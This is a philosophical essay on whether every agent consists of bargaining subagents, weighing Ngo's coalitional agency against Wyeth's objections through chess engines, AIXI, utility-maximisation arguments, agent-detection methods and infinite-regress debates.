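A defender of the universal claim can still look for subagents inside the two programs. By Wyeth's standard, a part counts as a negotiator only if it has its own goal and that goal affects what the whole does. The part must adjust its behaviour to achieve the goal, and the goal must be able to conflict with those of other parts. At the furniture company, a night watchman who hates the new chair has a goal, but it doesn't affect what the company does.

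The chess engine's MIN nodes are its model of the opponent, so they always pick what is worst for White. That makes them the obvious candidates for subagents, but a furniture company that works out how a competitor would respond to the chair doesn't turn the competitor into one of its departments. A MIN node also has no way to bring about the outcome it supposedly wants. By returning the recapture, it stops White from losing a queen, which is the opposite of what an ally of Black would do. The MAX nodes do work in White's favour, but they all use the same scores, so they have nothing to negotiate.

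The terms of the evaluation function are better candidates for subagents. One counts pieces, the other counts legal moves, and the engine's choice is a compromise between them, so one could say that each has its own objective. However, neither term does anything to raise its share of the score. Each returns a number when the engine calls it, and would return the same number even if the other term always determined the move.

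A programmer could build a chess program that meets the conditions and would therefore be a coalition. One search might aim only to protect the king and another only to win pieces, each with a limited budget for influencing the choice of move. The first search would then have a reason to save its budget for attacks on the king and to misrepresent how much losing a pawn mattered to it. An ordinary engine plays chess without these competing searches or budgets.

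It is harder to show that MC-AIXI-CTW has no subagents, because its mixture works like the prediction market in which the sales and finance departments bet on demand. One can describe tree A and tree B as traders who bet on the next bit, with B winning money from A whenever a 1 appears. The trees make different predictions, and their weights determine how much each influences the forecast.

The suffix trees have no goals, though. A trader in Ngo's market wants to end up richer and could stay out of a bet it doesn't understand, whereas a suffix tree's forecast doesn't depend on what happens to its weight. The trees differ only in their predictions, and the program uses their combined forecast to pursue a single reward that doesn't come from them. In the five-bit example, the program also stores only 63 sets of counts and nothing that corresponds to tree number 200,000, so most of the supposed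 subagents are terms in a sum that the program never computes one by one.

Someone who believes every agent is made of subagents could still count traders without goals as subagents. But the term would then apply to the components of any weighted average of forecasts, including two thermometers whose readings are averaged.

### When subagents stop mattering

Other agents do seem to contain subagents, and for them Wyeth relies on an idea from statistics called screening off. One fact screens off another if, once the first is known, the second adds nothing to a prediction. A whole agent screens off the goals of its parts if

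P(action | the whole's beliefs and goal, the parts' goals) = P(action | the whole's beliefs and goal)

The furniture company fails this test. From its expected utilities of 40 and 38, one would predict a full launch, but the company launched in two cities with a cap on spending. To predict the cap, one has to know about the finance director. If the departments had instead adopted the company's figures and acted on them, knowing what sales and finance each wanted would not improve the prediction.

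Wyeth's example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some form the float, and others do the stinging, digesting and reproducing. They are so closely joined that none can survive alone. A casual observer takes the colony for one animal because it behaves like one. Wyeth concludes that, from a distance, it is best viewed as a conventional agent that sails around and catches prey. He says that subagents that cooperate this tightly turn into gears of a larger machine.

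Wyeth expects this to be the normal outcome because evolution favours animals that learn enough about their surroundings to get what they need, and an internal arrangement that doesn't help with this has no reason to persist. Keeping several incompatible models of the world may help an agent, but he doubts that conflict between them does. He suspects that better designs can provide the robustness Ngo wants without the conflict, though he doesn't describe one. He adds that a loose coalition could collapse by choosing a leader at random, and he thinks successful machine learning systems support his view.

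Wyeth presents the man o' war as a sophisticated case of subagent structure, so it doesn't show that some agents have no subagents. At most, it shows that mentioning the subagents adds nothing to a description of how the colony behaves, which counts against defining agents by their subagents. But the description can leave them out only while they cooperate. If one group of members started growing at the expense of the rest, a theory of the whole colony would do little to explain what happened. Ngo's interest in internal conflict is largely an interest in such failures of cooperation.

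Wyeth also questions whether living things are agents at every level. He credits Scott Garrabrant with the observation that a kidney, which is between a cell and a person in scale, looks less like an independent agent than a cell does. This is a problem for the idea that agents consist of agents at each successive level. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that every agent has subagents, because a person could still have cells as subagents. The observation is only an intuition, and Levin, who sees problem-solving at every level of the body, would probably reject it.

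Even the division of animals into cells may have little to do with robustness. Wyeth points out that doubling a cell's width multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, which leaves half as much surface to supply each unit of volume. A large animal therefore needs many cells, whether or not a coalition makes better decisions. Computers don't face that limit. Transistors aren't agents, and in Wyeth's view agency first appears at the level of the whole computing cluster, when engineers train a language model on it. He allows that the model might contain subagents.

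A reply to Ngo on another forum describes a middle case, in which a subagent keeps its goal but loses most of its influence. Someone who wants caffeine decides on coffee and starts a mental process to get it. The coffee machine is broken, so she decides on tea instead, and the coffee process has to give up. If it were free to pursue its own goal, it would try to drag her to a café or interfere with the decision to have tea. The reply suggests that minds have learned to manage such processes by limiting what they may consider and shutting them down when necessary. A subagent managed this closely works like an instrument, and its goal looks like a mere means to an end.

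This account fits Wyeth's picture of gears, but it adds a drawback he doesn't mention. The restrictions that control a subagent also prevent much of its useful thinking, so closely managed subagents seem weaker than free ones. The alternative is to choose subagents that can be trusted because they value honesty and cooperation for their own sake. A mind that did this would contain real subagents with some independence, as Ngo expects. So far, the only evidence for all of this is one person's observations of minds and teams.

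### Listening without being a coalition

The commenter who said that a single agent could simply listen to others meant that the agent would choose another agent, or any computation, for reasons other than the answer it will give. The listening agent would commit to using the answer in a certain way before hearing it, and then keep that commitment. For example, a sole trader could decide in January to launch no product that her accountant objects to, and stick to that in June when the accountant objects to her favourite chair design. She would behave much like a company with a cautious finance department, even though the accountant would not be a part of her.

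Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the idea of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with one another. They could in principle, but a company's personnel policy is much easier to talk about than thousands of promises between colleagues, and some events, such as a political battle over that policy, are hard to see from any one person's point of view. He also expects agents that listen to one another to form clusters, and thinks that anyone who talks about an individual has already decided which cluster to count as one.

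The commenter answered that one still wouldn't want to say that companies can have agency but individuals can't. The company analogy supports treating coalitions as agents, which Wyeth never denied, but it gives no reason to think that an individual must be a coalition. The commenter admitted that the idea of listening to computations was mostly an intuition.

### Agreement only in the limit

Ngo thinks coalitional and AIXI-like agents converge only in the limit of optimal planning, and this is also his reply to the argument that a good enough coalition acts like a single maximiser. He notes that even Stockfish, his example of such planning, is vulnerable to neural-network engines. Outside chess, no agent can calculate as Stockfish does, so he would expect conflicts between an agent's parts to keep affecting its behaviour.

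This reply is aimed at Wyeth's use of AIXI as a standard. It doesn't address the simple chess engine, which is far from optimal and also has no subagents. Wyeth treats AIXI as a measure of how well an agent performs that implies nothing about how the agent works inside. Veness and colleagues similarly treat it as a definition of the best behaviour when computation is unlimited, which can then guide the design of practical programs. MC-AIXI-CTW shows that this approach can work. But Ngo could point out that the program came close to the optimum in eight of its games, where he would expect the two theories to agree. Pacman is the better test, because the program played it imperfectly and still worked as one planner with one forecast and one reward.

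Wyeth's later doubts about Bayesianism also bear on AIXI, because AIXI predicts with a Bayesian mixture. Such a mixture has a strong guarantee if one of its models is true. For example, if the true model starts with weight 1/32, the mixture's expected squared errors never total more than ln 32, or about 3.5, however long it runs. The guarantee weakens as the best available model gets worse. Wyeth now doubts that an agent that is part of the world can ever have a true model of that world among its hypotheses. He also thinks that with limited computing time, it may be impossible to build a mixture that covers every hypothesis the agent could use.

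He still endorses Bayesian learning where a reasonable set of hypotheses contains the truth. When no hypothesis is true, he sees it as one unusually principled way of combining expert advice. He has also come to appreciate methods that use partial experts, which give forecasts on only some questions. An extreme case is Garrabrant induction, which assigns probabilities through a market of traders and which Ngo cites in support of his own design.

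Wyeth has moved some way towards Ngo's view of beliefs. But his doubts about Bayesian learning don't require him to accept coalitional agency, and he hasn't. A partial expert can make forecasts without having a goal, and the chess engine never relied on Bayesian learning.

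## The case that decomposition stops at something simpler

If a chess engine can be an agent without subagents, then perhaps something equally simple lies at the bottom of a person or a company. Ngo agrees that the decomposition stops somewhere. There are at least four proposals for where:

- subagents that maximise expected utility in one very narrow task
- parts with no mind at all
- parts whose agency has dwindled to almost nothing
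- parts too simple to understand their own situation

Two of these come from Ngo, and they are hard to reconcile.

### A subagent that picks up cups

Ngo's example of a bottom-level agent is a subagent that picks up a cup. It looks about one second ahead. Its utility is 1 if it has picked up the cup by then, 0 if it hasn't, and −10 if it has knocked the cup over.

Ngo gives no probabilities, so suppose the subagent can grab the cup quickly, close the fingers around it slowly, or leave it alone:

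| Action | Picks it up | Doesn't pick it up | Knocks it over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick grab | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Slow grip | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Leave it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

It chooses the slow grip. If the cup were empty and made of plastic, the penalty for knocking it over might be only 1 point. The quick grab would then be worth 0.83 and the slow grip 0.59. With these probabilities, the quick grab is the better choice when the penalty is below 5.

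The furniture company made the same kind of calculation, but the cup-picker ignores everything after the next second. It would make the same choice even if someone were going to bump the table five seconds later. Ngo therefore distinguishes it from the maximisers that people in his field usually discuss, whose goals have no limit in time or scope.

There is a reason for the decomposition to stop here. Ngo expects coalitions where an agent needs new concepts, and a subagent that deals only with cups, fingers and tabletops has little use for new concepts. He says the same of subagents that recognise shapes in the visual field.

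He also says that the difference between a planner and a rule of thumb becomes unclear in such simple domains, because there is so little to plan in one second. But if a rule of thumb can count as a maximiser, it is unclear which systems the term excludes.

### Why a rock maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed how to describe any behaviour at all as utility maximisation. Let π(*h*) be what a system does after a history *h*. Then define

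U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise

Any system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 point at every step to whatever the system actually does, because no other behaviour could earn more. By this standard, a rock on a table is a perfect maximiser, and so is a robot whose motors twitch at random. If the robot breaks down at noon, the function assigns a point to breaking down then.

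The construction needs a small change when time is limited. Suppose a game ends after three moves if the system follows π, but lasts ten if it deviates on the first move. Following π earns 3 points, while deviating once earns 9, so a maximiser would deviate. Awarding no points after the first deviation fixes this.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but says Shah overlooks an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

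This is a serious problem for Ngo's base case. If the agents at the bottom are just things that maximise some utility function, then the rock, the cup and the table all qualify. Another reviewer thought Shah had misread the claim he was attacking, and took the claim to be that any goal-directed agent must be an expected utility maximiser. But that doesn't help with the base case, because one would already need to know which systems are goal-directed.

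Shah's own essay suggests one way to exclude the rock. He would usually expect goal-directed behaviour from a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it, because an explicitly represented function has to be fairly simple. The chess engine has such a function in its code, and the rock doesn't. The cup-picker has one if something in the brain stores the equivalent of 1, 0 and −10, but there may be only a reflex that these numbers happen to describe. Ngo says only that he is open to describing such subagents as maximisers, which is compatible with either possibility.

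### Restricting the utilities

Another response is to allow only some utility functions. Ngo considered this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), before he proposed coalitional agency. His example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If its utilities depend only on the state of the world at each moment, it has wasted $150. If they can depend on the whole history of the world, the agent may value the round trip itself, and no behaviour counts as incoherent.

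Allowing only utilities over momentary states would exclude some reasonable goals. A writer might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether she succeeded, since records could be lost or false.

Ngo also found that this restriction doesn't exclude any behaviour, because nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back slightly older and with memories of San Jose. An observer can call the trip incoherent only by ignoring every difference that people consider unimportant. Ngo concluded that it was better to predict behaviour using Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness than using formal coherence. He later added that he still stood by the broad argument but was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful.

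The cup-picker satisfies this restriction on utilities, because people care whether a cup is in someone's hand or on the floor. But some rocks satisfy it too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, which people also care about.

A more recent objection to Shah is that evolution and machine learning penalise systems that run around in circles, so they rarely produce a system with an overwhelming preference for doing so. Another commenter agreed, but noted that this adds a premise about how people build and train AI systems, and that Shah's point was that the argument needs such a premise. The premise does separate the person picking up a cup from the rock, because years of practice shaped how the person reaches, while nothing shaped the rock to fit the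 pipe.

### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take a different approach. They accept that any system can be described either as an agent with a goal or as a device that reacts to its inputs, and they ask which description predicts its behaviour better. They start by giving the two descriptions equal probability and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

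Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible agents, and M_device is the same for many possible devices.

Some of the following examples come from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees". The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the board without looking ahead. Describing its reactions would take an enormous list of numbers, but its goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to express.

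Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices could react only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them. Agents wanted to reach a balloon and usually took the best step towards it. The numbers below are the negative natural logarithms of M_device and M_agent, so the lower number marks the better description:

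| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight walk to the magenta balloon favours the agent description over the device description by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because that balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be unlikely to get there.

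In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing it as a device scored 64.5. Describing it as an agent with one fixed goal scored worse, at 92.1, but describing it as an agent that could switch goals scored better, at 30.3. Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. A coalition whose two members took turns steering might produce the same path, and the current method couldn't distinguish it from a single agent that switched goals.

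Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of this approach. It considers only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also has trouble when a system has very few possible behaviours, because no description can be shorter than "it always goes left". The second criticism matters most at the bottom of a hierarchy, where the parts have the fewest behaviours. "Close the fingers slowly" is about as simple as "get the cup without knocking it over", so the cup-picker is probably a borderline case like the thermostat.

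### Whether it would act differently

Kenton and colleagues propose a test for agency that excludes rocks. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

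- Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse goes right, but if the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, it will learn to go left, given enough trials. The rock wouldn't change if someone widened the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

The test also excludes some systems that people might want to include, such as a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, for most AI systems trained by trial and error, the training process counts as an agent but the finished system generally doesn't, because it no longer adapts.

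A cup-picker that actually calculated expected utilities would pass, provided that something kept its probabilities up to date. But when a person puts on glasses that make everything appear further left, her first few reaches miss the cup and only become accurate with practice. This adjustment takes many reaches, while the cup-picker looks only one second ahead. If the cup-picker does its own learning, it is more complicated than Ngo's description suggests. If a larger system retrains it, the cup-picker is like the thermostat and counts as an agent only together with that system. This is particularly awkward for a base case, because the larger system may be one of the agents that cup-pickers were supposed to help explain.

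The number of agents the test finds also depends on how much detail an observer includes in the model. In a common design for learning programs, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the critic estimates 3 for left and 5 for right, so the actor goes right. If the reward for left rises to 8, the critic revises its estimate and the actor starts going left. If someone freezes the critic's estimates, the actor keeps going right no matter what the rewards are. Kenton and colleagues' method therefore finds two agents, a critic that aims for accuracy and an actor that aims for a high estimate. If the observer leaves the critic's estimates out of the model, the method finds one agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate descriptions of the same program.

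The method can also merge agents. When a human and a robot assistant have exactly the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it. As it stands, the method can separate subagents with different goals but may group together those with the same goal.

### Parts with no mind

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky's decomposition ends in agents that each do something requiring no thought, so he doesn't need maximisers at the bottom. For example, when a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder relies on simpler agents that start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others that find a block, get it and put it in place, and getting it takes further agents for grasping and moving. The intelligence comes from how the agents are organised. Minsky calls a group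 of these agents an "agency", and HAI Lab's *Blueprint* has adopted the term for groups of interacting AI agents.

Dennett defended this kind of explanation in *Brainstorms* (1978). An old objection to theories of the mind is that they secretly rely on a homunculus, a little person in the head. If seeing consists of a little person watching a screen, one still has to explain how the little person sees. Dennett replied that homunculi are harmless if each is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain. A theorist can replace a clever homunculus with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with a team of even stupider ones. Eventually the jobs become so simple that a machine could do them.

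The furniture company's purchasing works similarly. A head of purchasing decides which suppliers to trust, a buyer compares their prices, and a storeroom clerk watches the pile of timber. If the clerk's only job is to ring a bell when there are fewer than twenty planks, the company can replace him with a scale and a switch.

The philosopher William Lycan defended a similar view in *Consciousness* (1987), but he denied that there is a single level at which jobs end and hardware begins. For example, a nerve cell looks like hardware to someone studying memory, but someone studying the cell itself sees it as having a job to do, with its membrane and molecules as the hardware.

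This approach has the great advantage of explaining agency through things that are not agents. A theory that ends with cup-pickers still has to explain how a cup-picker can have probabilities and utilities.

However, this means giving up the claim that every agent has subagents. The switch in the storeroom has no subagents, so the claim is false if the switch counts as an agent. If it doesn't, the smallest system that counts as an agent is made entirely of non-agents, so the claim is still false. This is no problem for Minsky, who wanted to explain minds in terms of mindless parts, or for Ngo's weaker position.

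Ngo's hope for a scale-free theory is harder to sustain, because switches and scales have no interests to bargain over. Something other than bargaining must turn them into the first agent that can bargain, so that step would need a different theory from the one that describes everything above it.

A recent account of how people might design AI systems gives more detail about what the non-agents could be. It divides agency into four components:

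- goals
- the ability to make plans
- knowledge of the situation
- the ability to carry plans out

An effective agent needs all of them in some form, but they can be in different places. The furniture company could keep its delivery goals in a written policy, get routes from Google Maps, look up orders in a database and send out vans with drivers. Google Maps can plan a route without having the goal of getting anyone there. If the vans were driverless, the whole delivery system might pursue a goal even though none of its parts was an agent.

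Most existing examples are less clear-cut because the parts are people. A board may do much of a company's planning, and a doctor may act for a patient in a coma, but directors and doctors are agents who set aside their own goals for the job. The account's proponents also think a powerful general planner without goals may be difficult to build. If so, mindless parts may be easy to find in a delivery system but much harder to find in a system that can plan almost anything.

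### Agency by degrees

So far, this section has treated each part as either an agent or not. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, an unsigned web page, instead reads Levin's claim that all intelligence is collective as meaning that there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents. On this reading, if every system could be scored for agency, a system with score *x* would consist of parts with scores of *x* − ε, where ε is fairly small.

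Whether such a series ends depends on how ε changes from level to level. If a person scores 1 and each level loses 0.05, then the score after *n* levels is

1 − 0.05*n*

and it reaches 0 after 20 levels. If the score halves at each level instead, it is

(½)ⁿ

which is below one in a million after 20 levels but never reaches 0.

A series can also go on for ever while hardly declining. If a person scores 1 and the first level loses 0.05, the next 0.025, the next 0.0125 and so on, the losses add up to less than 0.1. The parts at every level then score above 0.9, which is nearly as much agency as a person has. The series is guaranteed to end if every step is at least some fixed size *d*, because a score that starts at 1 can fall by *d* at most 1/*d* times before it reaches 0.

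One could also choose a minimum score for being an agent. With a minimum of 0.5, the last agents are at the tenth level in the series that loses 0.05 a level, and at the first level in the halving series. But this reintroduces the line between agents and non-agents that the approach was supposed to avoid.

Real systems don't fit the formula very well, although the idea of degrees is attractive because any sharp line between a cell and a switch seems arbitrary. Perhaps half a dozen levels, such as organs, cells and molecules, separate a person from an atom. If the person scores 1 and the atom 0, the average step is about 0.17, which is not especially small. In the simple chess engine, nearly all the agency disappears in one step, because the engine has a goal and a way of pursuing it, while its piece counter only adds numbers.

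The score may not even fall at every level. If Garrabrant is right that a kidney looks less like an agent than a cell does, the score rises from kidney to cell. Another possible exception comes from a conjecture in the unsigned notes that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too slowly to share complex values, and so mainly aim to survive. If complex values count towards the score, a very large company might score lower than its employees.

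Nobody has said how to measure the score, either. Orseau and colleagues' method produces a number between 0 and 1, but that number is the observer's confidence that the agent description is the better one, not the amount of agency. It was 0.08 for the triangle's random walk, and a longer observation would usually move it closer to 0 or 1.

### Parts that understand their situation

According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo seems to have privately proposed a clearer criterion, that a part should count as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. The notes explain this as responding strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its own purposes. They present the proposal as their author's understanding of Ngo's view, so it is weaker evidence than his own essays. But it is consistent with *Coalitional agency*, where Ngo assumes that subagents have some situational awareness.

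The test fits his theory well, because a part that doesn't know about the other parts can't bargain with them. The finance department could understate its forecast only because it knew the company would average the reports. A scale in the storeroom has no such knowledge, so it can't exaggerate a reading to influence the result. The test also excludes a database that holds facts about the company but has no purposes of its own.

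To see whether the cup-picker passes, suppose another subagent wants to use the same hand to scratch an itch. It has a 60% chance of taking over the hand before a slow grip can succeed, but it never acts in time to stop a quick grab. The slow grip now picks up the cup with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the risk of knocking the cup over stays at 0.01, the slow grip is worth 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, while the quick grab is still worth 0.20. A cup-picker that knew about its rival would therefore choose the quick grab, but one that knew only about cups and fingers would still choose the slow grip.

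Nothing in Ngo's description suggests that his cup-picker knows about rivals. He gives it a tiny domain so that it won't need new concepts, and "another subagent that may take my hand" is a concept from outside that domain. The cup-picker as he describes it therefore probably fails the situational-awareness test. He still calls it a subagent, so his narrow maximisers conflict with the test.

He could require situational awareness only of subagents that bargain. The cup-picker would then be an agent that doesn't bargain, and the simplest bargaining agents would be made of parts that can't bargain. He would need a separate explanation of how those parts combine, as he would with Minsky's mindless parts.

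He could instead say that situational awareness comes in degrees and that the cup-picker has a little, since it responds to where the hand and the cup are. That would fit his admission that such awareness is less plausible at lower levels. But a thermostat responds to room temperature, so a standard low enough to include the cup-picker might also include the thermostat.

A simple chess engine doesn't know that it is a program on someone's computer, but it counts as an agent if its beliefs and aims explain its moves. If a company installed the engine in a larger machine, it would be an agent and a part of that machine, but it would not be a subagent by this test, which requires situational awareness. Ngo could avoid this by requiring situational awareness of every agent, but that would exclude the chess engine. If he requires it only of parts, whether something counts as an agent depends on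 whether it belongs to something larger, which a scale-free theory shouldn't allow.

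## Whether endless decomposition is incoherent, and what a base case settles

Every proposal for a bottom level has problems, so a defender of coalitional agency might consider doing without one. Ngo's talk of subsubagents already suggests a series with no end. Wyeth calls such a series untenable but doesn't explain why. Philosophers have argued about endless series since Plato, and many think some are harmless.

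### A proof that there are no agents

The objection fits into a short argument. A proper part of something is any part other than the whole.

1. Every agent has an agent as a proper part.
2. Every chain of ever smaller proper parts comes to an end.
3. Therefore, there are no agents.

Suppose the furniture company has shrunk to two people, a saleswoman and an accountant. Each has two mental modules, one for planning and one for habits, and the modules have no parts. A module therefore can't have an agent as a part, so by premise 1 it isn't an agent. The saleswoman's only parts are her two modules, so she isn't an agent either, and the same goes for the accountant. Since none of the people or modules in the company is an agent, the company isn't one either.

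The general proof runs in the other direction. Suppose there is an agent. It has an agent as a proper part, which has a smaller agent as a proper part, and so on for ever. Premise 2 says that no such chain exists, so there was no agent to begin with. The argument is valid, and anyone who believes in agents has to reject a premise:

| Position | Premise 1: every agent has an agent as a part | Premise 2: every chain of parts ends |
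|---|---|---|
| Every agent is a coalition, taken literally | Accepts | Must reject |
| Some agents have no subagents (Wyeth) | Rejects | Can accept |
| Decomposition stops at something simpler (Minsky, and Ngo in his reply to Wyeth) | Rejects | Accepts |

Someone who thinks agency decreases gradually from one level of parts to the next would object that the argument treats "agent" as a yes-or-no term. Their view also requires endless parts if the degree of agency halves at every level and never reaches zero.

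Rejecting premise 2 is less eccentric than it sounds. Schaffer (2003), in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, argues that there is no evidence for a smallest level of matter. Physicists found electrons, protons and neutrons inside atoms, then quarks inside the protons and neutrons, and some have proposed still smaller things inside quarks. Predictions that the search was nearly over have a poor record. In 1894 Albert Michelson thought that most of the underlying principles of physics were probably in place, and in 1979 Stephen Hawking expected physicists to finish by the end of the century, using a theory that has since been abandoned. A finished theory might describe fields instead of particles, and any particles it did describe might still have parts. Schaffer concludes that we should withhold judgement. Callender (2001), in *Why Be a Fundamentalist*, replied to an earlier version of the paper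 and was not convinced.

But the literal view needs endless agents, not just endless parts. A person weighing 70 kilograms contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If every agent divided into just two separate agents, the person would contain more agents than atoms after 93 rounds of division. A defender of the view would have to find agents smaller than an atom, and then smaller ones inside those. Matter might divide endlessly below the quark without any of those parts having beliefs or aims.

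### Which endless series do harm

Every whole number has a successor, and nobody objects to the endless series that results. Other endless series do seem to be a reason to reject the theory that produces them. Nolan argues in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* that regresses can be objectionable for several different reasons, so showing that a theory leads to a regress isn't enough to justify rejecting it.

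Sometimes a theory that generates an infinite regress contains a contradiction. In one version of Plato's theory of Forms, large things are large because they share in a single Form, Largeness, which is itself large. No Form can share in itself, so Largeness and the other large things must share in a second Form, then a third, and so on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, Ross Cameron explains that the extra Forms are only a symptom of the contradiction. The theory implies that Largeness shares in itself, because it is large, but also that no Form can do so.

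The claim that every agent has subagents does not contain this sort of contradiction. A line one metre long divides into two halves, each half into two quarters, and the division never has to stop. If the segments were agents, every agent would have subagents. Mathematicians have built rigorous models of objects whose every part has smaller parts, and Schaffer cites these as evidence that endless division is at least logically consistent. The contradiction in the proof above appears only when premise 2 is added.

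A theory can also be consistent but conflict with what people know about its subject. If every event were caused by an earlier one, there would have to be infinitely many past events, yet cosmologists have good evidence that time began a finite time ago. The events could still all fit if the gaps between them became ever shorter, unless time has a smallest unit. Similarly, the strongest argument against the claim that every agent has subagents is that a person contains a finite number of atoms. This shows that the claim is very probably false, but not that it is incoherent.

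The *definition* of an agent as cooperating subagents has a further problem, which resembles one that the philosopher F. H. Bradley raised about properties. Suppose we explain what it is for a chair to be brown by saying that the chair is bound to the property of brownness. That also says that something is a certain way, so it needs the same kind of explanation, and so does each explanation after it. In Cameron's view, whether this matters depends on what the person asking wanted to know. None of the explanations will help someone who has never understood what it means to say that a thing is a certain way. But someone who already understood that, and wanted to know what in the world makes the statement true, can say that the one brown chair makes all of the statements true.

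The regress is a bigger problem for the definition of an agent as several cooperating agents than for the factual claim that every agent contains others, although Wyeth's objection treats the two together. The factual claim tells people something surprising if they already know what an agent is. But someone who asks what an agent is learns very little from the answer "several agents cooperating", and will learn no more by asking about those agents.

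Other endless series are merely extravagant. In an old story, the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on without end. Nolan thinks that two turtles are worse than one, that seven million are worse still, and that the infinite stack is the limit of a series of growing absurdities. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a theory should keep down the number of *kinds* of thing, but not the number of things of each kind. Endless subagents are therefore no mark against a theory by Lewis's standard, since any theory that has agents already includes the kind, but by Nolan's they make it about as extravagant as a theory can get.

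Cameron (2004), in *Turtles all the way down*, looks for a proof that chains of dependence must end, and finds that the usual arguments assume their conclusion. The best reason he can offer is that a bottom level gives one explanation for everything above it, whereas in an endless chain each thing has its own explanation and nothing explains them all. He treats this unity as a reason to believe that chains do end, but not that they must. Schaffer thinks other theoretical merits favour endless division, because it lets one explain the workings of each thing by the workings of its parts.

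Ngo could also claim unity for a scale-free theory, since one principle of bargaining would apply at every level. But an endless series can also be what Schaffer calls boring, with the same structure repeated at each level. Blaise Pascal, for example, imagined a tiny universe inside every speck of matter, with more universes inside its own specks. If every accountant contained two smaller accountants who did the same sums, premise 1 would be true of accountants, but knowing this wouldn't help anyone predict their behaviour.

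### Agency on loan

The most serious worry arises when each thing in a series depends on the next for what it is. Cameron gives the example of Anne, who has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has a bag of sugar, and nobody has less sugar than before, because each lender passed on a borrowed bag. If the chain had a last lender, the sugar would have come from that person, but in an endless chain it has no source.

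Leibniz argued this way about matter. He thought that if a composite thing gets its reality from its parts, and every part is composite too, then nothing would have any reality. Schaffer later agreed that in such a chain, being would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved". The same argument can be made about agency. If a company is an agent only because its departments are, and the departments are agents only because their staff are, and so on without end, then every level gets its agency from the level below and none has it independently.

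The philosopher Ricki Bliss thinks this argument confuses two questions. In an endless chain, each thing explains the one before it, so the chain explains why any particular thing is real. It doesn't explain why anything is real at all, and Bliss thinks it was never supposed to. Morganti, in *Dependence, Justification and Explanation*, also defends endless chains of dependence as coherent, and Ioannou, in *Source of Reality/Causal Capacity*, rejects the argument that inherited reality must have a first source.

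Graham Priest illustrates the gap with an endless row of objects, each either active or passive. Each active object makes the one before it active, and an object can become active in no other way. So either all of them are active or none are. The rule allows both arrangements and gives no reason to expect one over the other. If the row is active, one can explain why any given object is active, but not why the whole row isn't passive.

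This may be acceptable for a row of objects, since something outside the row could settle the question. But a definition of "agent" is meant to separate agents from other things, so it can't leave open whether an endless series consists of agents.

An endless series can avoid borrowing altogether. The epistemologist Peter Klein holds that a justified belief needs an endless supply of reasons. Suppose I believe it will rain because the barometer is falling. Klein requires a further reason to trust the barometer, another reason behind that one, and so on. But the falling barometer supports my belief because it makes rain more probable, and it would do so whatever the further reasons were. Those reasons have to exist for my belief to be justified, but they don't supply the support.

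A defender of endless subagents could copy this. Suppose a system counts as an agent because its beliefs and aims usefully explain what it does, and every such system happens to contain more of them. The company would qualify by its own behaviour, the finance department by its own, and so on down. No level's agency would depend on another's. The series would still need implausibly many agents, but it would not be empty or circular. Kulveit's test for whether a layer is an agent works this way.

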